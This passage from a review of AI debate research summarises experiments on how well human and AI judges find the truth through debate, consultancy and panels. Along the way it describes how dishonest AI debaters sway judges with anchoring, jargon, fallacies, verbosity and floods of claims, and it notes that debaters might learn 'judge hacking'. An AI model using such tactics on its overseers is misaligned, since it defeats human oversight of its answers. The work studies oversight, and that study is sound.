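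These judges were right 60% of the time without any arguments, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. The researchers estimate that people who can read the whole story score at least 89% on such questions, so debate closed nearly all of the gap between the judges and those readers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. The judges' more confident verdicts were more accurate. When Khan and colleagues set aside verdicts below 75% confidence, accuracy on the remaining 65% of questions was 94%.

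Khan and colleagues also tested how debaters' persuasiveness affects judges' accuracy. They built 20 debaters of varying skill, ranked them by how often they won, and then had each one debate a copy of itself. Judges were right more often when the debaters were more persuasive, but less often when consultants were more persuasive. Choosing the most convincing of several arguments seems to have helped the debater with the right answer more than the debater with the wrong one, perhaps because the right answer had better quotations to support it. A consultant defending the wrong answer also benefited from this selection, but had no opponent.

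This is the most encouraging result for debate as an oversight method, since it suggests that debate could work better as AI systems improve. But the judges in this part of the study were AI models, so the trend may not hold for people. There is only weak evidence that it does. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with skilled human debaters, human judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, but neither change was statistically significant.

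### How much of the gain comes from quotations?

In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges were 28 percentage points more accurate after a debate than when they judged alone. Consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for one answer, improved accuracy by 18 points, even though the adviser defended the wrong answer half the time. Both methods gave judges quotations from the story, so adding an opponent accounts for about 10 points of the gain from debate.

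Khan and colleagues also tested the role of quotations more directly, again with an AI judge. Some debaters could only quote the story, some could only argue in their own words, and some could do both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate because it gave the dishonest side more room to persuade. Similarly, Parrish and colleagues found that people's accuracy rose with excerpts but not with arguments. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verifiable evidence, because without it a dishonest debater could make up another version of the story and the judge would have no way to tell.

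The amount of quotation can't explain why judges did better with debate than with consultancy, though. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, whereas the two debaters together revealed 3.5%. The researchers found that in 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key passage from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote that passage.

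So the opponent may help mainly by choosing evidence that the other side would rather leave out, and less by rebutting arguments. Neither study can separate these effects, which would take a double consultancy, where neither side replies to the other. The distinction matters in practice because two independent advisers are simpler to run than a debate and can't lead each other off topic.

Some of the remaining errors look avoidable. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed useful evidence in the story. In 25%, the judge had ended the debate after the opening statements, before either side could reply.

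A more basic limitation is that the debaters' only advantage over the judge in these experiments was having read something the judge had not. A short quotation can often show the judge the relevant information. If a debater is instead better at reasoning, there may be no quotation that would let the judge follow the argument.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject that people have strong feelings about, COVID-19, rather than the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The correct answers came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific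 articles.

Judges first answered alone, as a baseline, and rated their confidence. They answered again after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, all of which could cite reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

Rahman and colleagues report the greatest benefit for mainstream judges, whose final scores were 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The sceptics' final scores were 4.7 points higher with debate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Debate improved both groups by about seven points, so the benefit differed mainly because of consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' scores from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%.

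The opponent helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. When a consultant argued for a falsehood to a judge whose first answer was correct, the judge switched to the wrong answer in 71 of 140 sessions. Mainstream judges switched from a correct first answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but 8.6% of debates.

Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate, though still not very accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancies, where they heard a single adviser, which is worse than always saying 50%.

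The seven-point gain is much smaller than the 28 points that Khan and colleagues found over a judge with no information. The COVID judges already knew something about the subject, and a single quotation from a scientific article seldom settles a claim the way a line from a story can. Still, the COVID study is probably the more realistic test. In an October 2026 comparison of 507 human judges with AI judges, Carro and colleagues also found that people corrected their judgments through debate.

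### When one debater has a rhetorical advantage

In the experiments so far, both sides generally argued under the same instructions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side uses a style designed to exploit the judge's biases.

The experiment used four detective puzzles with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both knew the whole story and could interpret the evidence but not invent any. Each spoke three times, to set the scene, make the accusation and reply to the other side. The judge read only the debate.

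Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways:

- *Anchoring*: the debater kept returning to the facts it had presented first and built the rest of its case around them.
- *Verbosity*: the debater used far more words than it needed.
- *Fallacies*: the debater relied on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- *Jargon*: the debater used legal or forensic language to sound more expert.

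They did this to the culprit's accuser in half the rewritten debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in the other half. There were 64 manipulated debates and four ordinary ones. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a small bonus if they picked the culprit.

Of the 297 people who judged a manipulated debate, 174 (59%) sided with the manipulated debater, compared with the roughly half expected if the rewriting had made no difference. Liu and colleagues estimate the average shift at 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four styles moved judges toward that debater, by 7 to 11 points, but no single style's effect was statistically significant.

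Few judges noticed the manipulation. After giving their verdict, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported some biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 88 of the 297 (30%) correctly named the manipulated side, and 33 (11%) also identified the style. The 88 were no better than the others at finding the culprit, but they had chosen the manipulated side less often (48% against 63%). This does not show that spotting the manipulation protected them, because people who have already rejected a debater's case may be more willing to call that debater biased.

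Judges could explain their decisions, and Liu and colleagues sorted 242 of the explanations by the kind of reason given. Nine judges relied mainly on a contradiction in somebody's story, and all nine found the culprit. Eight of the nine had read a manipulated debate, and only two of those eight sided with the manipulated debater. Among the other 188 judges who explained a verdict on a manipulated debate, 119 did so. Four of the eight later named the manipulated side correctly, compared with 29% of the rest.

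There is too little evidence to conclude that looking for contradictions, which is easy to teach, protects judges from the manipulation. Fewer than ten judges did it, and all of them were judging the easiest of the four stories. Relying on physical evidence was much more common. Judges who did so were more accurate (77%, against 46% for all other reasons), but relying on it did not protect them from the manipulation, and they sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time.

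There are several reasons not to read the 8.6 points as the effect of rhetoric in a normal debate:

- The opponent never got to respond to the manipulation. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side and left the other side's speeches as they were, so nobody could object to the jargon or point out the fallacy. Debate is supposed to work through exactly that kind of objection.
- Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI models towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The judges therefore saw manipulations selected for their effect.
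- The wordy version included an extra supporting reason, so it differed in content as well as length.
- The comparison with ordinary debates is untidy. In those, 71% of judges sided with the first speaker. Manipulating the second speaker's case cut this to 50%, but manipulating the first speaker's case left it at 67%, no higher than before. With only 72 people judging ordinary debates, this may be noise.

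However, these tactics were mild and were written without any knowledge of the individual judge. A debater that learned from thousands of verdicts might find much more effective ones, and judge hacking could begin this way.

The judges' accuracy is in some ways more worrying than the manipulation. In the ordinary debates, they found the culprit 37 times out of 72, about as often as they would have by guessing, although both debaters knew the whole story and neither was supposed to invent anything. This is partly because Liu and colleagues had picked the innocent suspect whom readers of each puzzle most often thought guilty. Judges might have done worse than chance without a debate, but nobody judged these puzzles without one, so we cannot tell whether debate helped.

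Judges were also right more often when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63%) than second (41%). But in each of the four detective stories the same side always went first, so the difference may only mean that the culprit happened to be accused first in the easier stories. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, had found that an AI judge favoured the second speaker.

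### Would an equally persuasive opponent cancel the advantage?

AI systems may now be persuasive enough to make such imbalances much larger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and averaged eight hours of paid research. They moved people by 8.3 points relative to a chat about something else, and the AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more than that.

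The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per message, while the debaters wrote about 54. Coaching the debaters reduced the AI's lead but did not eliminate it. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Most of the persuasive effect wore off within five to ten months, but that does not help a judge, who gives a verdict immediately.

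Nobody argued back in these conversations, and the policy questions had no answer key. They therefore resemble consultancy, and they measure persuasion instead of accuracy. To see what an opponent might change, it helps to split a judge's final leaning into parts (this is a simplification, not a model from any of the studies):

leaning towards the right answer = starting view + (honest debater's skill − dishonest debater's skill) + advantage of being right.

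If the debaters are equally skilled, the term in brackets is zero, so a difference in skill no longer sways the judge. This improves on hearing a single persuasive adviser, but it only returns the judge to their starting view. Debate beats a lone judge only if the last term is positive, meaning that a true case is easier to defend than a false one in front of this particular judge.

In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the last term was apparently close to zero, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. An opponent can increase it by exposing false claims, provided the judge can tell valid rebuttals from bogus ones. Verified quotations let the judge do this, which may be why debate did so well with hidden stories. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests that an AI judge of legal arguments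 that can't evaluate two competing arguments should find them equally convincing, and so shift less overall.

Equal skill is also hard to guarantee, even when both debaters are copies of one model. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, four models debated moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion before an AI judge. The models were more persuasive when defending the position they had favoured beforehand. This helps the judge if that position is correct, but gives the wrong side the more persuasive debater if it is not. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a developer could favour one side in a contest between two users of the same system by deciding which positions the system will argue for.

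The number of claims in a debate can also be a problem. If each side can make 37 claims, and a false claim takes one sentence to state and four to refute, the honest debater will run out of time or the judge will lose patience. Khan and colleagues limited each argument to 150 words, about half the length of the AI messages in the persuasion study. A word limit leaves the opponent fewer claims to answer, though those claims may still be false.

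The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), is more hopeful about the persuasion results. He argues that if AI persuades by supplying facts, it can only persuade people of what the evidence supports. But the participants mostly could not tell real facts from invented ones, so his argument applies better to a debate in which something checks the evidence before the judge relies on it.

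## Do weaker AI judges gain from a debate as people do?

Training an AI system through debate would require many verdicts, and human verdicts are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker AI model as the judge. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues compared people and AI models as judges of debates on the same questions. People became more accurate, while the AI judges' results ranged from a clear improvement to a steep decline, depending on the model.

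### The first broad test

Early experiments with AI judges, such as those by Khan and colleagues, relied on stories that the judge could not read. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues studied what happens when the debaters are more capable than the judge, not just better informed. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections. Three collections came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a much smaller model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

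Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every dataset. But when no article was hidden from the judge, even judges moderately weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing over judging alone. According to Carro and colleagues, the same results show that debate can lower accuracy when the judge is much weaker than the debaters or is the same model. Adding turns or giving the judge room to reason made little difference.

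Kenton and colleagues also tried *open debate*, in which one debater argues for the answer it believes and an opponent argues for the other. Compared with open consultancy, judges did slightly worse when the first debater had chosen correctly, but were much better at noticing when it had chosen wrongly. The better format therefore depends on how often the stronger model is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

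Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges' training was partly to blame. Developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly, so weighing two opposing arguments may be unfamiliar to them. If so, training models to judge debates might improve the results.

### Ten technologies and 507 people

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, mirror molecules, pictures of black holes and supersonic aircraft. For each topic, they wrote a true general claim and a false one, along with ten pairs of narrower statements. For supersonic aircraft, the false general claim is that nobody has built one that flies reliably. One narrower pair, about American policy in the 1970s, consists of the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and the false statement that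 it funded exploratory research and then lost interest.

Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and neither had a source text to quote. Each had to stay consistent with the general claim on its side, so the debater defending the research story also had to argue that reliable supersonic aircraft did not exist. In the opening round of one debate, this debater said that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist", while its opponent pointed to Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976.

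Participants first said which general claim they believed, and roughly half believed the false one. They then chose between the two narrower statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The consultant argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 41.3% were right before and 57.6% after. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant instead, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right statement, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched away from it. After a consultancy, 16 of the 39 who had been wrong (41%) and 18 of the 41 who had been right (44%) switched, so the consultant changed many minds without making people more accurate.

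Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although their accuracy did not improve. After a debate, average confidence rose from 58 to 68. Among people who had seen a debate, confidence was still somewhat informative about accuracy, since verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts.

This is good evidence that debate helped people correct themselves, but weaker evidence that debate is better than consultancy. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve, and finished nine points above it. With groups of this size, a nine-point gap in final scores would occur by chance about one time in four even if the two formats were equally good.

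Among people who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% after the debate, so most still chose the false statement. The rise was not statistically significant on its own. Judges in the hidden-story experiment by Khan and colleagues reached 88%, but they could rely on verified quotations, while the judges here had only two confident accounts of the facts. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no expert in the relevant fields checked them.

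Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, and the second figure is not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues infer that corrections carry over to related questions, because people who answered the question they had read about scored nearly the same, at 57.6%. But the true difference between the two groups could be anywhere from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment was too small to show whether corrections carry over.

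### The same questions before AI judges

Carro and colleagues had eight AI models judge the debates, first without an assigned belief and then with instructions to take the view of someone who held either the true or the false general claim. They assigned these beliefs to imitate the human sample, in which about half of the people started out mistaken.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after a debate. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change after correcting for the number of tests.

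| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4* | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 53.8 → 60.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 52.3 → 50.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 → 62.8 | 53.1 → 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2 → 58.6 | 63.1 → 43.8* |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 → 47.5* | 44.2 → 39.8 |

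When judges were not assigned a belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after debates, and only Gemma got significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 4 lost six points after debates, which narrowly missed significance, and eight points after consultancies, which was significant. Debate was no better than consultancy for that judge.

People gained more from debate than most AI models did, but they were not better judges. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was still right 79% of the time, though its accuracy had fallen, while people had improved to only 58%. The AI models had probably seen most of these facts in training, so the debaters had little to teach them and could mislead them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief.

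The assigned beliefs were meant to test the second case. Debate made GPT-5.2 follow its assigned belief more closely, so its accuracy rose from 86% to 99% when the belief was true and fell from 17% to 6% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead corrected some of its assigned errors, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. But an assigned belief is an instruction, and these instructions also told the judge to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the instruction to hold it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an AI judge would handle a mistake of its own.

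The three smallest models had a more basic problem, which was that they favored the side they read first. The order carried no information, because both debaters wrote at the same time. Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct side came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 68% and 27%. Most of these models' decline after a debate came from the debates in which the correct side was second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such order effect.

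Presenting every debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, keeps this bias from favouring one side overall, but it doesn't make any single verdict more trustworthy. Anyone using a small model as a judge could at least ask it twice, once in each order, and ignore the verdicts if they disagree.

### Panels of judges

Several judges might do better than one unreliable judge. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The improvement from before to after the debate was statistically significant for both methods, and the weighted vote had the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

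But the lead over a simple majority amounts to two groups out of 72. Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting, since the individual voters had already gained 13 points. Carro and colleagues formed the groups afterwards from people who had taken part in other parts of the study, so nobody sat on a voting panel.

In another part of the study, discussing a debate in a group did not make people's answers more accurate. Groups of two to four people read a debate, answered alone and then discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes. A neutral coordinator opened the discussion with prepared messages, encouraged everyone to take part and closed it. Accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it and 62.2% after the discussion. The gain from the debate was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Average confidence still rose during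 the discussion, from 66 to 71.

Carro and colleagues also had individual participants chat with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Those participants went from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the chat, and this gain was not significant either.

The AI panels had three or seven members, each with an assigned belief, and whichever belief was in the majority led by one member. Half of the panels had a majority for the false belief, so a vote that followed the assigned beliefs would be right about half the time. The first set of panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4:

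- Three-member panels that voted were right 53.8% of the time after a debate, or 55.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Neither was a significant improvement on the panel's accuracy before the debate.
- Three-member panels that discussed the debate without having to agree ended at 50.0%, almost exactly where they had started.
- Three-member panels that had to reach a consensus fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion, a significant loss. Nearly all of it came from panels with a majority for the true belief, which fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

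The harm from forced consensus may come partly from how panels were scored. Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it never agreed, which happened 4.1% of the time, and the total loss was only about five points. A panel that fails to agree is less dangerous than one that agrees on a falsehood, because someone can send the question to another judge.

Discussion helped one kind of panel, in which the seven members came from a mixture of five models. Accuracy in these panels was 61.3% before the debate, 58.3% after it and 64.3% after the discussion, so debate and discussion together raised it by only three points. Mixed three-member panels made a similar gain from discussion, and panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 lost about three points, but neither change was significant.

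Copies of one model tend to share the same errors, and judges in a minority often give in to the majority, so a mixture of models could plausibly help. But the judges on the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, such as religion or political affiliation, so Carro and colleagues cannot say which difference mattered. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three by any method, so the extra judges seem hard to justify.

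### When a critic helps

The results so far show that AI judges differ in how much they gain from debate, but not why. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues proposed an explanation based on two measurable conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says.

The study tested debate on two sets of problems with definite answers. In the 976 programming problems, a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and produce the next grid exactly. One copy of a stronger model proposed a solution, another copy criticized it, and a weaker model judged. The judge saw the full problem and the full solution. The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic.

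Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which treats correct and incorrect solutions as two classes. For each class, *precision* is the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right, and *recall* is the share of solutions in that class that the judge identifies. The two combine into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. If 90 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves all 100 is 90% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.47 because its F1 for incorrect solutions is zero. A judge that rejects five of the ten incorrect solutions and five correct ones is also 90% accurate, with a macro-F1 of 0.72.

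Debate raised macro-F1 for three of the five model pairs. The next table gives the gain over consultancy in points (hundredths), the share of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a wrong solution, and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Debaters and judge | Problems | Gain from debate | Wrong solutions accepted: consultancy → debate | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
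|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 (not significant) | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

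In the three pairs that gained, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected almost no additional correct ones. Reducing wrong acceptances matters more than reducing wrong rejections if the verdicts serve as rewards in training, because accepting a wrong solution reinforces the model's faulty reasoning. But about 40% of the Claude proposer's solutions were wrong, so a judge that accepted wrong solutions in 18.5% of its verdicts still approved nearly half of the wrong ones.

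**The critic has to be more accurate than the judge.** In the three pairs that gained, the critic was more accurate than a lone judge who saw only the problem and the solution. In the other two, the critic and the lone judge were about equally accurate, so the judge had nothing to gain by following the critic. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough.

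A rerun with a stronger judge supports this condition. Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first pair with a model as large as the debaters. The judge's score when working alone rose from 0.66 to 0.80, while the score after a debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge needed less help.

**The judge has to check what the critic says.** One programming problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposed program accepted some totals that are too small for any such tree. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, found no fault and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the smallest possible total. The judge then worked through its own case with three nodes and a requested total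 of 3, saw that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program.

The judge from the gpt-oss pair did the opposite on another problem. The proposed program failed when the input was zero, and the critic pointed this out, although it misstated the program's output. The judge wrote out a table in which a special rule made the program handle zero correctly. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

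In both pairs that failed to gain, judges checked solutions less often when a critic was present. They seem to have relied on the critic's opinion instead. Another AI model, Claude Opus, estimated the checking rates from samples of the judges' reasoning, and no person verified its labels. The fall from 82% to 31% is probably too large to be explained by labelling errors, but the exact figures are less reliable.

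A weaker judge has more to gain from a good critic, but it may also be less able to check the critic's claims. This would fit Kenton and colleagues' finding that debate helps most, if it helps at all, when judges are weaker than the debaters but not too weak. Carro and colleagues tentatively explain their own results in a similar way, suggesting that Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters in ability and the small models were too far behind. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it was one of the stronger judges and still gained.

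### How far to trust the two conditions

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The three pairs that gained met both conditions and the other two met neither, so the experiment cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough. The pairs that gained also included the most capable models, so general ability might explain the split just as well. The experiment could also have missed gains of up to about three to five points, so it does not rule out a small benefit in the other two pairs.

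The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues originally instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test. When they removed these instructions for the first pair, consultancy improved while debate barely changed, and debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. They consider the lower figure more reliable. With both the simpler instructions and the stronger judge, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer significant. However, simpler instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse, so they do not help every judge.

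In the pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 after hearing the critic was within three points of the critic's own, so someone who trusted the critic could have skipped the judge and used the critic's opinion. The judge is worth having when the critic might be dishonest. This experiment didn't test that; its instructions described the exchange as a collaboration.

### Did the rebuttals matter?

Elasky and colleagues also ran a shorter version in which the judge saw the solution and the critic's opening assessment but no further speeches. For the three pairs that gained from debate, the short and full versions led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time, and their macro-F1 scores did not differ significantly. With the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, but macro-F1 did not improve.

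A single critique therefore gave nearly all the benefit and, with the Claude models, cost $0.76 per puzzle, compared with about $1.55 for a full debate. Part of the advantage of a debate over a single adviser may come from having a second, independent opinion rather than from the argument that follows. But the second opinion has to assess the same solution as the first. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two consultants on the programming problems, each defending its own solution, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly and the smaller one did worse.

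The result isn't evidence against the theoretical protocols, in which each turn narrows the dispute to a smaller claim, because these rebuttals were free-form speeches about a solution the judge could already read in full. Elasky and colleagues also leave open whether rebuttals help in training debaters, as opposed to judging a finished answer.

Problems that come with an answer key are easier to score, but the key can be wrong. In earlier experiments on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate raised the share of test-failing solutions that judges accepted from 30% to 90%. They traced much of the problem to the benchmark. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, but its test was written for one day fewer. Two debaters who read the task correctly could persuade the judge to approve a program that the test would reject.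 A later review, done largely by AI models, flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

Many of the questions people want better oversight of, such as whether an experiment is well designed, have no answer key. Elasky and colleagues think a critic might help with these by pointing out hidden assumptions, but they did not test this. In the research note *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) report the discouraging early result that debate gave little or no advantage over a lone judge in spotting deliberately sabotaged research.

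## Does discussion among AI agents beat a simple vote?

In most comparisons that give both methods the same amount of compute, discussion among AI agents does about as well as a vote on their independent answers. Voting is simpler, so discussion is worth using only when it does better. There are some such cases, and theory gives some idea of where to look for them.

### The first reported gains

Most later experiments closely follow a procedure that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which agents answer alone, then read one another's answers and revise their own before a final vote. On arithmetic problems, Du and colleagues reported 67.0% accuracy for a single agent, 69.0% for a vote and 81.8% for debate. That is a large gain, but they did not say whether the vote counted as many answers as the debate generated, so it may have used far fewer.

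### What a vote can do by itself

Suppose three agents answer a question with two possible answers, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is correct if all three agents are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%). A simple vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time, without any discussion.

Copies of one model rarely make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that one question in five contains a trap that fools every agent, and that each agent is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the vote now gains much less:

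| Agents voting | Independent mistakes | One question in five fools everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.8% |

With the trap questions, no number of voters can raise accuracy above 80%. A vote can also do worse than a single agent. If each agent has a 40% chance of being right on a question, a majority vote is right 35.2% of the time with three voters and 26.7% with nine, because voting amplifies whichever answer is more common.

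Discussion could improve on a simple vote when the most common answer is wrong but an agent in the minority has the right one and can explain why. It could also do harm if the majority talks that agent out of the right answer.

### How a shared mistake spreads

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) models an agent that infers an underlying idea from everything it has read, then writes an answer based on that idea. In this model, each answer from another agent multiplies the weight of the ideas that would make that answer likely.

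In the earlier question about Sweden, suppose an agent considers 1967 four times as likely as 1963. It then reads three answers of 1963 and treats each as twice as likely to appear if 1963 is correct than if 1967 is. Three doublings turn odds of 4 to 1 for 1967 into odds of 2 to 1 for 1963. That would be reasonable if the other three agents had looked up the date separately. But if they are copies of one model that all confused the vote in parliament with the switch on the roads, their answers count as roughly one piece of evidence, and the agent should still favour 1967 by 2 to 1.

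Estornell and Liu proved that in this model, as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round changes the leading idea falls towards zero. They also proved that the more agents share a misconception, the lower the group's average accuracy at the end. Both results assume that agents combine answers in this way, which simplifies what language models do. But when they showed language models eleven answers and varied how many of them agreed, the models became more likely to repeat an answer as it became more common, as predicted.

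### Why talking may not raise expected accuracy

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, reached a more general conclusion by treating an agent's belief in the right answer as a *martingale*, a sequence of random values in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current one. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up or down with each bet but on average stays the same.

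Their model works like drawing balls from a bag. Suppose each of three agents has a bag with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. It then adds one ball to its bag for each answer the group gave, including its own. The possible results of one round are:

| Right answers in the group | Chance | Belief in the right answer afterwards |
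|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 10/13 = 76.9% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 9/13 = 69.2% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 8/13 = 61.5% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 7/13 = 53.8% |

The beliefs in the last column, weighted by the chance of each outcome, average exactly 70%, which is where the agents started. The accuracy agents gain after a good first round cancels out what they lose after a bad one.

The theorem covers each agent's expected belief, not the final vote. In this example, one round of discussion makes the vote slightly less accurate, lowering its chance of being right from 78.4% to 78.0%. All three bags now hold the same mix of balls, so an unlucky first round makes all three agents more likely to be wrong.

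The result depends on some strong assumptions:

- Each agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it listens to.
- Every answer counts equally, however good the reasoning behind it.
- Agents learn nothing except one another's answers, so nobody looks anything up or checks a calculation.

The second assumption could easily fail, because real agents read one another's reasoning. But when Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five agents from round to round, it barely changed.

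A team of different models violates the first assumption because its members start with different beliefs, but that alone may not help. Choi and colleagues extended the proof to such teams and found that individual beliefs can drift, but a measure of the whole group's belief is still a martingale. To raise expected accuracy, something has to give right answers more influence than wrong ones.

Sharing confidence may help discussion beat a simple vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected belief in the right answer rises if agents weight answers by stated confidence and that confidence is correlated with being right. More varied opening answers also help by making it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer, but they don't change how the discussion works after that.

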